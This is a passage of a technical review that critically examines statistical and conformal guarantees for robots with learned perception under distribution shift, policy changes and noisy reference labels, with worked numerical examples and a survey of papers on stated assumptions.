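The team first records runs in the new environment, with the true state known at every step. For each region, it counts how often each of the K possible estimates occurred, n₁ to n_K. Before the new runs, every combination of K output probabilities counts as equally likely, which corresponds to a Dirichlet distribution with all its parameters equal to 1. Bayes' rule then simply adds the counts:

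Dirichlet(1, …, 1) becomes Dirichlet(1 + n₁, …, 1 + n_K).

Finally, a computer draws many sets of output probabilities from this posterior distribution. The region's conformance, 1 − γ_s, is the share of draws in which every probability lies inside its interval.

The theorem requires all regions to lie inside the model at once, but Peper and colleagues report the median conformance over the regions because regions with little data have very low values. The posteriors of different regions are independent, so the probability that all regions conform is the product of their values. If the new runs visited only 20 regions and the median was 0.78, at least ten regions would have a value of 0.78 or less, and the product would be at most 0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.08. Even the lowest single value, which the paper calls conservative, is only an upper limit on this product.

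A median can still indicate a shift. To get a 1 − γ for the theorem, a team could use the union bound and set γ to the sum of the γ_s over all regions. With 576 regions and γ = 0.2, the γ_s could average only about 0.00035.

### Waypoint following and Mountain Car

In the first case study, a simulated agent starts in the corner of a 12 × 12 square and must come within 2 units of a waypoint at (10, 10) in fewer than 100 steps, without touching two of the walls. It has access to its own position but only to noisy estimates of the waypoint's. Peper and colleagues divided the square into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. With α = 0.05, the model checker computed a success probability of at least 0.69 from the corner and at least 0.84 from (7.5, 7.5).

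They then recorded 1,000 runs in each of 14 environments. Four had the original noise, and ten added a constant bias to the estimated waypoint. The table shows all four matched environments and three of the shifted ones.

| Bias | Runs that succeeded | Median conformance |
|---|---|---|
| None (four environments) | 100% | 0.65, 0.71, 0.76, 0.78 |
| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0.0000 |
| 2.60 | 26.3% | 0.0000 |
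| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0.0000 |

All ten shifted environments had a conformance of 0.0000, so any threshold between 0 and 0.65 separates them from the matched ones. However, the comparison leaves out every bias between 0 and 2.45. Peper and colleagues counted an environment as shifted only if its success rate was clearly outside the range computed from the model, 0.58 to 1, and they could not classify the smaller biases conclusively. The smallest bias in the table is larger than the radius of the goal. The results show that the method detects large shifts, but not how small a shift it can detect.

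The second case study is Mountain Car, with a network that estimates the car's position from noisy images. The car must reach the goal within 200 steps. The model checker gave a probability of at least 0.9991 that it does so from two reported starting states. In one of them, the car is 0.25 units from the goal and moving towards it at 0.07 units per step, the highest speed allowed. It therefore needs only about four steps and doesn't have to build up speed, which is the hard part of the task.

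For validation, Peper and colleagues recorded 50 more episodes with the same image noise. They plot the resulting conformance against α but report no validation at a different noise level. In their example images, the position error was 0.25 at the original noise level and 0.46 at 2.5 times that level, which suggests that a shift would matter. The only tests under shifted conditions therefore come from the waypoint task, which has no camera or neural network.

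### The guarantee as one number

An engineer may want a single probability that the next run in the new environment satisfies the formula. With probability 1 − γ, the system lies inside the model and satisfies the formula with probability at least 1 − β. Otherwise nothing is known, so the worst case is 0. Therefore

P(φ) ≥ (1 − β)(1 − γ).

For β = 0.05 and γ = 0.2, the bound is 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. If there is no evidence that the labeler still fits the model, γ is 1 and the bound is 0. The true probability can be much higher, as in the environment with a bias of 2.45, where half the runs succeeded.

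Setting β = 0.2 and γ = 0.05 also gives 0.76, but the risk to a fleet is different. With γ = 0.2, there is a one-in-five chance that the guarantee fails for every robot in that environment at once, whereas with β = 0.2, up to a fifth of the runs may fail even if the model is right.

The size of the tiles affects both factors. The last column of this table multiplies them, taking the median conformance at face value.

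| Tile width | 1 − β | Median conformance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.036 | 0.464 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.067 | 0.450 | 0.03 |
| 0.75 | 0.695 | 0.314 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.9998 | 0.406 | 0.41 |

In each matched environment, all 1,000 validation runs succeeded, which directly puts the success probability above 0.9947 at 99% confidence. Even the best product is far below that bound. As with emergency braking, the model's advantage is that a team can reuse it.

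### Dependence on the prior

The choice of prior can decide the result when data are scarce. In the paper's Mountain Car example, 28 new estimates from one region fall into four of eleven error classes. The posterior still gives the seven empty classes a combined probability of 7/39 ≈ 0.18, because the prior counts as one imaginary observation in each class.

Suppose a labeler gives 30 correct readings in a region, and the model allows a total error rate of up to 5%. If the labeler has two possible outputs, the uniform prior gives a conformance of 1 − 0.95³¹ ≈ 0.80. With eleven possible outputs, the same 30 readings give about 0.00002, because the prior now includes ten imaginary errors, and reaching 0.80 would take about 240 correct readings. Merging or splitting output classes therefore changes the conformance without adding any information about the labeler.

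The prior also assigns a conformance before any data arrive, which is 0.05 in the two-output case because the allowed range covers 5% of all possible error rates. An engineer who does not regard this initial value as evidence should use γ = 1.

One way to test the influence of the prior is to repeat the calculation with several reasonable priors and report the lowest result.

### When the policy changes

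A new policy can invalidate a measured error rate even if the environment stays the same. Suppose a labeler misses 2% of puddles at close range and 20% at long range, and its confusion matrix combines both ranges in one row. Under a slow policy, 90% of the puddle images are taken at close range, so the measured miss rate is 3.8%. Under a retrained policy that drives faster, half of the puddle images are taken at long range, and the miss rate rises to 11%.

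Conformal bounds have the same problem, which is why Geng and colleagues require calibration runs from the controller they verify. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured the effect on 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm, using a network that predicts what the arm's camera will show after an action. They kept the network fixed, calibrated mostly on small movements and tested mostly on large ones. The table shows how often the true outcome fell inside sets meant to contain it 90% of the time.

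| Total variation between the samples | Ordinary calibration | Reweighted calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.3% |
| 0.25 | 81.6% | 90.6% |
| 0.46 | 69.0% | 91.8% |
| 0.64 | 55.0% | 90.9% |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. "The error stays within its bound" is an event, so a shift can lower its probability by at most the total variation between the old and new distributions. *C-GRPO* (2026) uses this fact to bound the loss of coverage while a language model is being trained, and its method recalibrates at every training checkpoint to reduce that loss.

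The loss grows with the number of steps in the run. If the total variation distance between the old and new policies' action probabilities is at most d in every state, the distance between their distributions over T-step runs is at most 1 − (1 − d)^T, the same expression as for independent labeling errors. With d = 0.001 and T = 200, a guarantee of 0.95 falls to about 0.77. An engineer who has both policies can calculate d, but can't calculate the equivalent for a change in the weather. However, retraining often changes the chosen action completely in some states, which makes d equal to 1, and the bound then gives no information.

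### Repairing a bound after a limited shift

Mittal and Gupta's reweighting gives each calibration example a weight equal to its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, so errors count for more in situations that are more common under the new policy. When the weights are estimated, the guaranteed coverage is 1 − α minus the total variation distance between the true new distribution and the one the weights imply. This distance was below 0.01 in the experiment.

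The repair requires that the same situation and action still lead to the same distribution of outcomes, and that every situation the new policy will meet sometimes occurred under the old one. It also reduces the information available from the calibration data. At the strongest shift, 500 calibration examples provided about as much information as 73 equally weighted ones. Capping the weights at 5 to limit this loss reduced coverage to 83.8%.

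The guarantee covers one prediction at a time. For a whole run, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step, so a ratio of 1.05 at every step gives a weight of about 17,000 after 200 steps. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such ratios are hard to evaluate, which has limited the practical use of conformal methods under shift.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, enlarge the bound instead. Their example is a car whose driving influences how a pedestrian walks. A conformal radius q bounds how far the pedestrian strays from a predicted path during a whole run. If the car's control inputs change by at most Δ at any step, the pedestrian's path changes by at most cΔ, where c is a constant that depends on the system and the length of the run. The radius for the new policy is therefore

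r_new = q + cΔ.

The calculation is circular because the new policy depends on the new radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues solve this by assuming that a change in the radius shifts the pedestrian's path by at most κ times that change, with κ below 1. If q is smaller than the old radius r, the new radius is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). In their test with quadcopters, r was 8 m, q was 1.31 m and κ was 0.6, so the first update gave (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 ≈ 3.82 m. After five updates, the radius was about 1 m.

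In the pedestrian simulation, this method kept coverage at the 90% target. When the researchers recalibrated after each change of policy but omitted the term cΔ, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds. Coverage also collapsed when they kept the first calibration throughout. In the quadcopter test, the quadcopter avoided collisions under every method, probably because the other aircraft had learned to avoid it and reacted little to the change of policy.

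The safety guarantee requires a safe initial policy and a valid constant c. The proof that the radius converges also requires κ below 1/3, a condition the quadcopter test did not meet. Each update has a 5% chance of an unrepresentative calibration sample, so after 20 updates the union bound no longer guarantees that every update was valid.

The same approach could work for perception errors that change gradually with the robot's position, but it doesn't suit true-or-false labels, because a tiny movement can change "wet" to "dry".

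Other repairs give weaker guarantees. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that one existing method controls only the long-run average error, and another has a proof of convergence but not of coverage after each update. Recording new runs under the final policy and calibrating again requires the fewest assumptions, but somebody has to supervise the robot during those runs.

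### When the reference labels are wrong

All these methods compare the labeler with reference labels from people, better sensors or other models, which can be wrong too. The cost of such mistakes follows from a short argument. Let S be a run's error score based on the true labels and S̃ its score based on the reference labels. A team computes a conformal bound q from calibration runs scored with reference labels. If the same process also labelled the new run, that run would be exchangeable with the others, so

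P(S̃ ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α.

S and S̃ can differ only if the new run's reference labels contain a mistake. If this happens with probability at most ε, then

P(S ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α − ε.

With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, the guarantee falls from 0.95 to 0.93. To restore 0.95, the team can calibrate with α = 0.03, which takes at least 33 runs instead of 19. Here ε applies to a whole run, so if people mislabel one frame in 1,000, independently, a run of 200 frames contains a mistake with probability 0.18, and no choice of α can restore 0.95.

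*Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) states a similar correction based on total variation. Its formula increases α by a term close to ε, but it should decrease α by that term, because a larger α makes the prediction sets smaller.

If the reference is a measured position that is never wrong by more than e metres, each true error is at most e metres larger than the measured one. The bound therefore grows from q to q + e but holds with the same probability.

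In practice, wrong reference labels often make a bound too cautious. Einbinder and colleagues calibrated an image classifier on labels from one person, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 people on roughly 5% of images. The resulting prediction sets contained the majority's label 93% of the time, above the target of 90%. Random labeling errors make the classifier look worse than it is, which enlarges the sets. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) describes the same effect for numerical estimates, where the intervals can become very large.

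Mistakes that favour the labeler have the opposite effect. In another of Einbinder and colleagues' experiments, examples of the rarest class carried the label of the most common one, and coverage fell below the target. Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, derive the size and direction of the change for each class k. The guaranteed coverage is 1 − α plus the average of

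Δ_k(t) = P(score ≤ t | true class k) − P(score ≤ t | reference label k)

at the calibrated threshold t. If the images that carry the label k are easier for the classifier than those truly in the class, Δ_k is negative and coverage can fall below the target.

Errors shared by the labeler and the reference system are a particular danger for "never" requirements. Suppose a labeler misses 10 of 100 puddles, and the reference system misses 5 of those 10 because of the same reflections. The reference data then contain 95 puddles, of which the labeler missed 5, so the measured miss rate is 5.3% instead of 10%. A team that uses one vision-language model to check another could easily make this mistake.

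### How often papers state these assumptions

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, surveyed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on the control, verification and run-time monitoring of cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by software). They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. Their example of an assumption that connects a proof to the real world is "no distribution shift", which a team can test by comparing run-time data with the calibration data.

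Of the 637 tags for assumptions, 53.8% concern the mathematical model and only 8.5%, or about 54 tags, concern sensing or perception. At least 50 of the 104 papers therefore have no assumption tagged as sensing or perception. Safety was the most common type of guarantee, at 27% of the guarantee tags, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the support for safety than for feasibility or performance.

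Some of these papers may not involve perception, and others may include it in a broader assumption about the model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their manual tagging can hide such cases and that their sample probably contains too few studies of perception and deployed systems.

The survey counts how many assumptions papers state, but not how many they test. Li and colleagues recommend stating the sensing and perception conditions behind each guarantee, such as a minimum detection rate, and showing how the result changes when those conditions get worse. They also recommend reporting the confidence in the data separately from the probability that a run succeeds.
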